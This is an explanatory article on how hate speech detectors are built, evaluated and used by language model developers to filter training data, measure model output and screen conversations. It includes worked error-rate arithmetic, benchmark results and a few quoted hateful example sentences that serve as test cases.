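# Hate speech detectors as filters and safety evaluators for language models

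## What hate speech detectors are and where developers use them

A hate speech detector is software that assesses whether a text is hateful, usually by giving it a score between 0 and 1. Websites adopted these tools to moderate what their readers wrote. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have since adopted them for three jobs: removing hateful text from the material a model learns from, measuring how much hate a finished model produces, and checking conversations between the model and its users.

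### Hate speech and toxicity

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and researchers often borrow a working definition from the United Nations. The UN's *Understanding hate speech* defines it as any communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about a person or group "on the basis of who they are". This includes their religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender and other characteristics such as disability or sexual orientation. The definition is not a legal one, and it is broader than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that international law prohibits. It excludes attacks on states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith.

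Toxicity is a broader and vaguer label than hate speech. The usual definition comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, whose Perspective service scores text for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion".

The sentence "Only an idiot would write a film review this bad" is toxic because it is rude and might well drive the reviewer away, but it is not hate speech because it attacks nobody's identity. "In my experience women make poor judges, though I have met some pleasant exceptions" is hate speech under the UN wording because it discriminates against a group defined by gender. Its tone is courteous, so a detector tuned to rudeness may give it a low score, though one could argue that the remark is "unreasonable" and therefore toxic as well. The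 labels overlap, and people disagree about borderline cases. Providers also define protected identities differently. Under OpenAI's *Moderation* categories, hateful content about chess players counts as harassment, because chess players are not a protected group.

The difference between toxicity and hate speech matters when reading research, because toxicity scores are easy to get but researchers often want to discuss hate speech. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of papers that used Perspective. Some used its separate identity attack score as a proxy for hate speech and typically acknowledged that the two differ. Others used the general toxicity score to answer a question about hate speech and did not mention the mismatch.

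### Five kinds of detector

The simplest detector counts the words in a text that match a list of slurs and swear words. A filter can drop a document at the first match, but the developers of ELMOD, a small German-first model for phones, wanted to keep documents that contain only an isolated swear word. *From Data to Device* (2026) explains that their filter limits the share of profane words to 0.005, or one word in 200. Anyone can inspect a word list, and running one takes almost no compute. But a word list ignores context, and it would pass the remark about women judges, which contains no word that such a list would include.

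A trained classifier learns from examples instead. People label texts as hateful or harmless, a training program adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels, and the classifier can then score unlabelled texts. One of two common types uses fastText, an open-source library that computes a score from the words and short word sequences in a text. This takes little enough computing to run on collections the size of the web. The team behind Dolma, an open collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for training language models, used fastText to build two classifiers from forum comments with labels such as "insult" and "identity hate". *Dolma* (2024) describes one as a "hate" detector and the other as an "NSFW" detector. For the NSFW detector, the team counted every comment tagged "obscene" as a positive example and the remaining comments as negatives.

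BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, represents each word in relation to the words around it, and it takes more computation to run. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) describes detectors of this type that IBM built for eleven languages. In the paper's examples, "Those people are very nice indeed" scores 0.0003. The score is 0.3588 with "very bad", 0.6120 with "shamelessly bad", and 0.9836 when an expletive replaces the adverb. None of these sentences names an identity, so the score tracks toxicity in general, which fits IBM's aim of catching hate, abuse and profanity with a single classifier. For some languages, the team also used lists of toxic words to collect training data. Sentences containing a listed word served as hateful examples and sentences without one as harmless examples, so a trained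 classifier can inherit part of its behaviour from a word list.

With a hosted service, the developer sends text to the provider's model, which returns the result. Perspective gives scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit language, and it handles 18 languages. Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free. It accepts text or images and returns an overall true-or-false flag, plus a flag and a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, two of which concern hate. The provider, not the developer, controls the model. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its model and warns that developers may need to recalibrate rules based on the scores.

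A guard model is a language model tuned to judge prompts and replies. *Llama Guard* (2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model, explains that such a system needs a taxonomy of risks, which become the classes, and guidelines that separate safe from unsafe content for each risk. The model reads a conversation and labels it safe or unsafe, giving the category of any violation. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) also take a written policy as input, and they return their reasoning along with a conclusion. An ordinary classifier is trained only on labels that people assigned under some policy, not on the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, they edit the policy and run the model again. This takes more computing time than using a classifier, and OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands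 of good labels can still perform better.

The last option is to prompt a general-purpose language model without special tuning. Evaluators call the model a grader when it judges another model's output. The prompt contains the text and a question, and the answer is a label or a number. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, tried this on news comments written by people. They asked Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 the question that human raters had answered about the same comments, with four options: very toxic, toxic, hard to say and not toxic. They also asked both models for a rating from 0 to 100 under Perspective's definition. They read the probability of the two toxic answers from five open models, which gives a score without a second question.

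### Scores, thresholds and errors

To turn a score into a decision, someone must choose a threshold, the value above which a text is flagged. At a threshold of 0.5, the IBM detector passes the sentence with "very bad" and flags the one with "shamelessly bad". At 0.7, it would pass both.

To evaluate a detector, testers compare its decisions with labels that people have given to the same texts. Each comparison has one of four outcomes, which the table shows for an invented detector and 1,000 invented texts, 50 of them hateful.

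| | Detector flags the text | Detector passes the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hateful texts that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, 40 of 100, or 40%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, 60 of 950, or about 6.3%. Precision and the false-positive rate both reflect the same 60 mistakes but divide by different totals, so a detector can score well on one and poorly on the other.

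Raising the threshold never causes more texts to be flagged, so the false-positive rate and recall either fall or stay the same. Precision usually rises, but this is not guaranteed.

The F1 score folds precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The harmonic mean stays near the lower of the two values, so high recall cannot make up for very low precision. Many researchers report a macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of the F1 for hate speech and the F1 for harmless text (0.96 in the table), here 0.75. The same detector on the same texts can therefore have an F1 of 0.53 or 0.75, so two published figures are comparable only if they use the same version. Accuracy is even less informative, because this detector is right 93% of the time and one that never flagged anything would be right 95%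 of the time.

Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of texts that are hateful. If only 5 texts in 1,000 are hateful, and recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, the detector flags 4 hateful texts and about 63 harmless ones, and its precision drops from 40% to 6%.

An overall false-positive rate can hide large differences between types of text. Yue and Vance looked at comments that a majority of human raters had not called toxic. Claude Haiku flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those that used it four or more times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups.

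### Filtering, measuring and screening

Some developers use detectors to filter text before they train a language model on it. *Apertus* (2025) describes how this was done for Apertus, an open Swiss model trained on text in more than 1,800 languages. Its developers trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages, scored web documents with them, and removed the highest-scoring 5% in each language. Because the cutoff is a percentage, each language loses the same share of documents however toxic its web pages are. The developers of Tucano 2, a family of Portuguese models, used a fixed score as the cutoff instead. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that their filter set apart 2.9 million documents, less than 1% of the total, and kept 372 million.

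When developers filter training data, false positives usually do more harm than false negatives. A hateful page that the detector misses is one among hundreds of millions, but the harmless pages it flags by mistake tend to share a trait, such as a topic or dialect, so the training data then contains too little text with that trait. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering for Perspective, warned of this in a June 2023 Tech Brew interview, *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*. She explained that people online harass certain groups so often that removing toxic text can also remove too much text about those groups, and a model may then treat "gay" or "Muslim" as toxic words.

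Developers test a finished model by sending it a set of prompts and running a detector or grader over the replies. OpenAI's August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 gives hate scores of 0.982 for the Sol version and 0.965 for the Luna version. The metric, "not_unsafe", is defined in the GPT-5.6 system card (the safety report that accompanies a release) and measures the share of replies that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. About 2% of Sol's replies and 3.5% of Luna's failed. OpenAI chose difficult prompts, drawing on cases its existing models had handled badly, so these failure rates do not describe ordinary traffic. The company cautions against comparing the scores with those in most earlier system cards, because graders, policies and datasets change.

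When a detector is used for measurement, both kinds of error affect the published number. The hypothetical detector in the table would report that 10% of the replies were hateful when the true figure is 5%. Misses are more dangerous when the number helps decide whether a model is fit for release, because they make the model look safer than it is and testers have little reason to reread replies that passed.

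OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-Live-1, a voice model, describes checks on both the user's input and the model's output during a conversation. When the checks detect potentially unsafe content of any kind, the system can steer or interrupt the response, play a spoken safety message, or show support resources in text.

When a detector screens messages, both misses and false positives affect people immediately, so Meta tested its guard model, Llama Guard 3, for both. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports how much the guard reduces policy violations and how much it raises the rate of false refusals when it filters prompts, replies or both. A miss can expose someone to an attack on their identity. A false positive does less harm, but where hate is rare, false positives far outnumber misses. At a false-positive rate of only 1%, a detector wrongly flags 10,000 of every million harmless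 messages. A developer who blocks every flagged message will notice these errors first.

### The rise and closure of Perspective

One detector, Perspective, has had an outsized role in this work. Google and Jigsaw launched it in February 2017 for the comment sections of news sites. At the New York Times, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*, a team reviewed an average of 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper could open only about 10% of its articles to comments. Perspective scored each new comment by its similarity to comments that human reviewers had called toxic, and publishers decided what to do with the score. Fortune (2017) reported that Jigsaw had gathered hundreds of thousands of comments for training through months of work with the Times and Wikipedia, and that The Economist and The Guardian had signed on to try the tool.

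By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Its customers were still using it to moderate text written by people. Coral, a commenting platform, let writers reword a comment before posting it, and FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the scores to issue warnings and bans.

Language model developers began using Perspective to evaluate their models, which its makers had not planned. Researchers at the Allen Institute and the University of Washington built RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that gives a model the beginnings of sentences and uses Perspective to score the completions. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all evaluated models this way. Hartmann and colleagues write that Perspective became widely used among researchers because it was free, answered in about a tenth of a second and had the backing of Google's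 reputation. Once benchmarks relied on it, later researchers also had to use it to get comparable results, and they kept using it after others had documented its flaws.

Perspective is due to close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to changes in AI capabilities, lower demand for a standalone tool, and a change in Jigsaw's mission. Jigsaw stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. To keep some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets.

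Their review also sorts 241 papers by what researchers did with Perspective. The team found most of the papers by searching three bibliographic databases. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective as a baseline for detecting toxicity or hate speech. Another 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to do social science research on online discourse, and 29 to filter pretraining data. The remaining 18 are critiques of the tool. Language model work accounts for 90 papers, more than a third of the total. The review misses companies that filter their data without publishing anything about it, so 29 is probably a low figure for that use.

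### The assumption behind all three uses

In all of these jobs, developers assume that a detector built on human-written text also works on the text they give it. How much the two kinds of text differ depends on the job. In filtering, people wrote much of the text, but Dolma's classifiers were trained on forum comments, and most web documents are nothing like forum comments. In screening, the user writes part of the text and the model writes the rest. In measurement, the model writes every reply.

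Some detectors were trained partly on artificial text. OpenAI added 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version of its moderation model. Some were sentence templates filled with either a demographic group or a random object such as "black blanket". On hateful content, AUPRC, a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall, rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 partly on unsafe replies that it had got a language model to produce. Such training does not show how well a detector judges the output of other models. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) set out to test this, and describes the idea that detectors work well on language model output as a strong assumption that nobody had thoroughly investigated.

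## Choosing a detector and setting its threshold

A developer who picks a detector before defining hate speech ends up with its makers' definition. It is safer to write down what the detector should catch, check whether its makers used the same definition, test it on cases with known answers, and then set the threshold.

### Writing down what to catch

Definitions of hate speech that sound alike can disagree about a large share of real hate. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group. Its protected groups are based on race, religion, disability and several other traits, but not politics or profession, so it counts "Death to all capitalists" as non-hateful. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), whose annotators labelled tweets in eight languages, counts "Greens are vermin" as hateful. Under its definition, 66% of the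 hate in German tweets was political. A detector built to *HateCheck*'s definition could let most of that hate through and still be working as intended.

Protected groups also vary by country. For *SEAHateCheck*, Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026) had local experts list the protected groups in six Southeast Asian countries, using each country's legislation as a guide. Every list includes religion, ethnicity and gender. Indonesia's list omits disability, only the Philippines' and Vietnam's lists include people living with HIV, and only Thailand's includes vulnerable workers.

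Platform rules can be even more specific. In November 2022, Facebook had 41 rules on hate speech, one of which banned offers of products or services that aim to change people's sexual orientation or gender identity. Annotators for *HateModerate* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) searched existing hate speech datasets for violations of that rule and found three. A classifier trained on those datasets therefore has almost no examples from which to learn the rule.

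### Comparing the detector with the definition

Perspective's documentation was better than that of most commercial services, but users still misjudged what it measured. Its public definition of toxicity is a rude or unreasonable comment that is likely to drive someone away. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions for labelling the training data let annotators mark a comment as toxic if it met either condition. A crude joke that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic in training, although it falls outside the published definition.

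Perspective also scores each text in isolation, without information about who is speaking, who the target is or what came before. If a user asks a chatbot whether an ethnic group is subhuman and the chatbot answers "Yes, of course", the answer looks harmless on its own.

Perspective scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Hartmann and colleagues say the published documentation omits. That is roughly 85 words of English, so hate speech later in a web page or long reply does not affect the score. Splitting the text into pieces avoids the limit but creates more chances for error. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one piece in 18% of harmless ten-piece texts.

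The scores are also easy to misread as probabilities. Jigsaw normalised them against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, but few real collections are. If nine in ten texts scoring 0.9 were toxic in such a balanced collection, that score would be nine times as common among toxic texts as among harmless ones. Where only 1% of texts are toxic, there are 99 harmless texts for each toxic one, so the odds that a text scoring 0.9 is toxic are 9 to 99, and only about one in twelve such texts is toxic.

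Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a change log. It announced updates in a discussion group but said it could not cover all of them there. A developer who had tuned a threshold could find that the same threshold flagged different texts months later, with no way to return to the earlier model.

The detectors that can replace Perspective after its closure have some of the same faults. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on datasets that Jigsaw released, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it also scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent. Hartmann and colleagues object that OpenAI can change the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest". Developers can reduce that risk by using a dated snapshot of the same model, as Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) did in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*.

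The mismatch can remain even when a guard model or grader accepts a written policy, because the model may not apply the developer's definition as intended. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* (Dragomir, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested seven definitions on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One definition, based on Croatian criminal law concerning public incitement to violence or hatred, had opposite effects on the two models. Compared with a basic definition, it lowered Qwen's false-positive rate from 31% to 21% but raised the share of hateful texts Qwen missed from 5% to 18%. Llama's false-positive rate rose from 43% to 47%, while its share of missed hateful texts fell from 3% to 2%. A developer therefore has to test the wording and the model together, because the policy alone doesn't show whether the model will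 flag more texts or fewer.

### Testing it on cases with known answers

The usual test of a classifier measures its performance on a part of its dataset held back from training. If the dataset has a quirk, such as slurs in nearly all its hateful examples, the held-back part has it too, and a classifier that has only learned to spot slurs will score well.

A functional test avoids this by checking one ability at a time with cases written for it. To decide what HateCheck should cover, Röttger and colleagues reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations whose work relates to online hate. They settled on 29 tests, 18 with hateful cases such as "I hate immigrants" and 11 with harmless cases that resemble them, such as "I love immigrants". Most cases come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups, so every group gets the same sentences. Five annotators judged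 each case, and the team removed those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 cases.

In December 2020 the team tested Perspective's identity attack score with a threshold of 0.5. Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. The table compares its accuracy on five of the tests with Llama 3 8B's in Dragomir's thesis, which used a basic definition of hate speech and one modelled on Reddit's policy.

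| Test | Example | Perspective | Llama 3 8B, basic | Llama 3 8B, Reddit-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful slurs | A slur used as an attack | 66% | 95% | 85% |
| Reclaimed slurs | A slur that group members use for themselves | 28% | 38% | 65% |
| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die." | 4% | 56% | 69% |
| Counter-speech quoting hate | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 16% | 3% | 34% |
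| Counter-speech referring to hate | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 18% | 13% | 33% |

The language model handles negation much better, but both do badly on counter-speech. Improving the wording of the definition helps only to a limited extent. Llama got 355 cases wrong under all seven definitions, and 195 of them were counter-speech. Qwen did best on counter-speech with a definition that explicitly excluded criticism of hateful content, but it still got more than half of those cases wrong. This weakness is a problem for testing chatbots, because a chatbot that objects to a user's hateful message will often repeat what it is rejecting. Llama and Qwen are both small models from 2024, so newer and larger ones may do better.

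A detector's scores on HateCheck's harmless and hateful cases need to be read together, because a detector that rarely flags anything will get most of the harmless cases right. SiftNinja, a commercial detector from the same 2020 study, got 96% of the harmless negated cases right, compared with 4% for Perspective, but it flagged very little overall and caught only 9% of the hateful cases.

A good result on both halves is also weaker evidence than it seems. Röttger and colleagues warn that passing a test shows only that a detector lacks one particular weakness. Zheng and colleagues later found that OpenAI's moderation service failed on about 1% of HateCheck but on 36.5% of the test portion of their own dataset, HateModerate. HateCheck's cases are public, so a provider may have trained on them or on similar sentences, which would explain at least part of the gap.

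HateModerate tests whether a detector follows a platform's rules. For each of Facebook's 41 rules, annotators searched existing datasets for matching hateful examples and filled gaps with examples they wrote or generated with GPT-3. The team then looked for harmless texts as similar as possible to the hateful ones. The dataset has 7,704 examples, with at least 100 for each rule. On average, the four detectors tested missed 34% of violations in the most severe of Facebook's four tiers, which includes dehumanising and violent speech, and 59% in the third tier. A developer whose policy also covers less severe violations would not see this difference in a single overall score.

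### Veiled hate and less-resourced languages

HateCheck's sentences are short and blunt, but much real hostility takes the form of an argument. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) gives a two-sentence example: groups that increase crime harm the community, and a certain group increases crime in our town. Neither sentence contains a slur or a threat, and the reader is left to conclude that the group should be expelled.

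The benchmark starts with 4,745 openly hateful posts. A language model turned each one into an argument by working backwards from the post's conclusion to premises that would support it. Two harder versions followed, one that replaces the group's name with a coded reference and one that reads like a social media post full of disclaimers and hints. Twelve detectors caught an average of 76.8% of the original posts, 43.5% of the arguments, 32.9% of the coded versions and 21.2% of the social media versions. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model, fell from 71.2% to 0.6%. GPT-5 mini had the highest detection rate on the social media versions, at 49.8%.

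The true drop is probably smaller than these figures. When three annotators checked a sample, they could infer a hostile view in 85% of the arguments but only 64% of the most veiled posts, so a detector that matched their judgments would not have flagged everything. Also, people wrote the open hate and a model wrote the rest, but this difference may matter little because annotators could tell the generated texts from real veiled hate only 57% of the time. A more serious problem is that the benchmark does not test for false positives. Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model, flagged more of the arguments than GPT-5 mini, but it may flag more of everything, including legitimate debate about immigration or crime.

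Su and colleagues also gave three models the unstated premise along with the text. On the most veiled posts, one model's detection rate rose from 23% to 92%. They conclude that detectors fail because they do not reconstruct the reasoning. That is plausible, but the premise is an explicit claim that the group does harm, so a detector that reacts only to open hostility would also improve.

For languages other than English, a developer can start with *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs, a known weak spot for detectors, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. SEAHateCheck extends the method to Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, and native speakers checked the translated cases.

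Ng and colleagues ran twelve language models on it. OpenAI's o3 did best, with F1 scores from 80 (out of 100) in Thai to 89 in Indonesian. Eight of the models did worst in Tagalog out of the four languages, and the other four, which were the strongest overall, did worst in Thai. The models again had the most trouble with counter-speech and negation. A model's list of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to how well it works in each. Perspective supports Hindi, but Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

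Training on local examples can help. Training SEA-LION, a model built for Southeast Asia, on 5,000 more labelled posts per language raised its F1 score in Tagalog from 58 to 74. But the same training lowered another model's Indonesian score from 67 to 56. The team suspects the cause was the Indonesian data, in which harmless posts far outnumbered hateful ones. None of the test cases was designed to mix languages, although people in the region often do so online.

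### What happens when hate is rare

Test suites contain far more hate speech than ordinary text. In HateCheck, 69% of the test cases are hateful. To find out how detectors perform on a typical day's tweets, Tonneau and colleagues randomly sampled 240,000 tweets from all those posted in 24 hours in September 2022, and three annotators labelled each one. On average, 0.7% were hateful.

They scored detectors by average precision, another name for the AUPRC measure that OpenAI used. The mean was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the day's tweets. Part of that fall occurs because hate speech is much rarer in the tweets. A detector that ranked texts at random would have an average precision close to the prevalence of hate speech, about 69% on HateCheck and 0.7% on the tweets, so 9.4% is poor but far above chance. Despite its faults, Perspective beat the other detectors in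 seven of the eight languages.

Offensive tweets that attacked nobody's identity also made detection harder. They were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones and made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. Detectors did better where the groups covered in academic datasets matched those that people attacked on Twitter. The team found no link between performance and the amount of labelled data, though twelve samples are few for such a conclusion.

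The effect of rarity is easiest to see with one detector's error rates. In the original HateBench study by Shen and colleagues, Perspective had a precision of 0.774 and a recall of 0.867 on a benchmark that was 46.4% hateful. Out of 1,000 such texts, it would flag about 402 of the 464 hateful ones. A precision of 0.774 means it would also flag about 117 of the 536 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 0.22.

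Now apply the same rates to 100,000 texts of which 1% are hateful. The detector finds about 870 of the 1,000 hateful texts. It also wrongly flags 22% of the other 99,000, or about 21,800. Of the roughly 22,650 flagged texts, only 4% are hateful. In general,

precision = recall × prevalence / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

The next table keeps recall at 0.87 and varies the other two quantities.

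| Prevalence | Precision at a 22% false-positive rate | At 2% | At 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 77% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 31% | 83% | 98% |
| 1% | 4% | 31% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 4% | 30% |

A false-positive rate of 22% is probably too high an estimate for everyday text, because HateBench consists of replies to prompts about identity groups, which are harder to judge than recipes or computer code. A developer can estimate the real rate from a random sample. Where hate is rare, almost every text in the sample is harmless, and a thousand texts are enough to distinguish a rate of 2% from one of 22%. Recall is much harder to measure this way because the sample contains so few hateful texts. The HateDay sample for Kenya had only 31 among 20,000 tweets.

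### Setting the threshold

Zheng and colleagues tested Perspective on Facebook's most severe rules. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the share of hateful examples it missed from 35% to 62% and reduced the share of similar but harmless examples it flagged from 65% to 43%.

Many researchers settle the matter by taking the threshold with the highest F1 score on a benchmark, as Becker and colleagues did (for some detectors, they found, the score drops steeply on either side). But that threshold suits the benchmark's prevalence, and F1 has no term for what each error costs. If a detector gave the true probability that a text is hateful, the developer should flag the text whenever that probability exceeds

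cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false positive, any text with more than a 10% probability of being hate speech is worth flagging. If a false positive is four times as bad as a miss, the cutoff is 80%. The same detector therefore needs different thresholds for different jobs. As the one-in-twelve example shows, developers need to recalibrate a detector's scores on their own text before using them this way.

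The main drawback of a low threshold in filtering is lost text. With the error rates from the worked example, a filter would delete nearly 23% of a web collection to remove hate that makes up less than 1% of it. When hate is this rare, the share of documents removed is almost the same as the false-positive rate, so a developer can decide how much text to give up and set the threshold accordingly, as with the 5% cutoff used for Apertus. Since missed hate matters little in filtering, a fairly high threshold usually makes sense.

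In measurement, a high false-positive rate can hide the very difference that testers are looking for. Suppose one model writes hate in 1% of its replies and another in 2%. At a recall of 0.87 and a false-positive rate of 0.22, the detector flags 22.7% of the first model's replies and 23.3% of the second's, and the two look almost identical. A stricter threshold might lower recall to 0.5 and the false-positive rate to 0.002. The detector then flags 0.7% and 1.2%, which understates the second model's hate but makes the gap plain. If testers know both error rates, they can estimate the true share of hateful replies:

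true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

This correction is sensitive to small errors when most flags are false positives. With the looser threshold, mistaking a false-positive rate of 0.22 for 0.21 raises the estimate from 1% to 2.5%. Testers have to use the same threshold for every model they compare. When they are searching for failures before a release, however, a low threshold is better, provided that people read the flagged text.

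In screening, the right threshold depends on what happens to a flagged message. Blocking it outright calls for a high threshold, because every false positive interrupts someone. Sending it to a reviewer allows a lower threshold, limited by how much reviewers can read. Tonneau and colleagues estimated how much hate reviewers would find using the best public detector for each language or country. If moderators reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20–40% of the hate in most samples. Reviewing 10% would raise that to 70–90%, but in English alone it would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day. A developer can combine both approaches by blocking the few messages with very high scores and sending those with the next-highest scores to reviewers.

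## Filtering hate speech out of pretraining data

Developers filter pretraining data because language models pick up the attitudes in the text they are trained on. In a small example, Tillmann and colleagues had RoBERTa, an open model from 2019, predict the last word of "I don't know that Persian people are that". Its top prediction was "stupid".

### From web page to decision

To filter pretraining data, the developer chooses a unit of text, scores each unit, combines the scores if the unit is smaller than a document, applies a threshold, and decides what to do with text that scores above it.

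A filter can block whole websites. UT1, a public blocklist of sites in categories such as adult content and malware, lets it reject a page without analyzing its text. This takes almost no compute, but it misses a racist comment thread on an ordinary news site. Scoring whole documents can catch the thread, though a few hateful sentences may barely change the score of a long page. Scoring each sentence separately catches them more reliably but ignores their context.

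The filter then has to combine the sentence scores into a document score. One option is to take the highest score. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) did this when they tested Perspective on web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining*. They split each page into 500-character pieces, kept the highest score and used a threshold of 0.4. Another option is to take the average, but many harmless sentences in a long page can lower it. IBM describes a third option, which is to use the share of sentences that score above a threshold.

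The threshold for documents can be a fixed score, as for Tucano 2, or a percentile, as for Apertus. A percentile makes sense when the scores mean little in absolute terms. *Apertus* trained its classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and harmless examples, so their scores, like Perspective's, do not give the probability that an ordinary web page is toxic.

Finally, the developer can drop the document, cut the offending sentences, use the document less often, or keep it with a label. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), shows how a developer can use some documents less often. Ai2 sorted web pages into 24 topics, one of them adult content, and 20 levels of quality, then chose how much text to draw from each of the 480 groups. A developer could do the same with toxicity scores.

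### One page through IBM's rule

Take an invented page from a village forum, with invented scores from a detector like IBM's.

| Sentence | Score |
|---|---|
| The council votes on the new bus route on Tuesday. | 0.001 |
| It would stop at the school and the health centre. | 0.001 |
| The last timetable was a bloody shambles. | 0.710 |
| Drivers say the lane is too narrow. | 0.004 |
| Immigrants are vermin and can walk. | 0.970 |
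| Whoever called immigrants vermin should be ashamed. | 0.640 |
| The 42 already takes forty minutes. | 0.002 |
| Women have no business driving buses anyway. | 0.380 |
| Does anyone know if dogs can travel? | 0.001 |
| The meeting starts at seven. | 0.001 |

At a sentence threshold of 0.5, three of the page's ten sentences (30%) count as toxic. IBM does not specify what share of toxic sentences should lead to a document's removal. A developer who discards documents with more than 20% toxic sentences would remove this page. At a sentence threshold of 0.7, only two sentences (exactly 20%) count as toxic, so the developer would keep it. The other ways of combining scores also give different results. At a document threshold of 0.5, using the highest sentence score (0.97) would remove the page, while using the average (0.27) would keep it.

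Only one of the three flagged sentences is hateful. Another is just swearing, and the third is an objection to the insult. The filter misses the sexist remark. A developer who removed only the flagged sentences, instead of the whole page, would therefore delete the objection along with the insult and keep the sexist remark.

A document's length also affects whether it is removed. If the same ten sentences were part of a 200-sentence thread and the other 190 were harmless, the toxic share would be 1.5% and the insult would stay in the training data. IBM accepts this because the rule is meant to remove documents "centered around hateful content", not every hateful sentence.

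### What different filters remove

The best-known word filter is the one used for C4, a collection of web pages that Google built to train its T5 model. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, explain that the filter removed any document containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". Longer pages are more likely to be removed because they contain more words that could match. If 2% of sentences contained a listed word, and those sentences were scattered at random, the filter would remove 55% of 40-sentence pages. The loss is smaller in practice because swear words cluster on certain pages.

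Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) compared seven filters on the same text in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most pretraining collections. They then applied the filters to text that named a person and counted how many of those mentions the filters removed. The ranges in the table cover four groups of people, divided by gender and origin.

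| Filter | What it removes | Mentions lost |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | Sentences with a listed word | 1.6–4.2% |
| Hatebase word list | Sentences with a listed term | 0.4–0.9% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | Sentences labelled as hate speech | 0.3–0.9% |
| profanity-check, an open classifier | Sentences scoring 0.8 or more | 0.2–0.9% |
| Perspective | Sentences scoring 0.8 or more | 0.11–0.13% |
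| Wikipedia-based quality filter | Documents too unlike Wikipedia | 11–17% |
| Reddit-based quality filter | Documents too unlike pages that Reddit users recommended | 33–45% |

C4's word list removes more text than the other four filters aimed at harm, but mainly because it matches sexual terms. Its five most frequent matches included "porn" and "nude". The Hatebase list matched more terms for race, but its top five also included "married to" and "of white", so some of the text it removed was probably harmless.

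Filters that remove similar amounts of text can remove different text. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check caught only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, 90% of which profanity-check also flagged. Replacing one classifier with another therefore changes what counts as harmful, even if the share of text removed stays the same.

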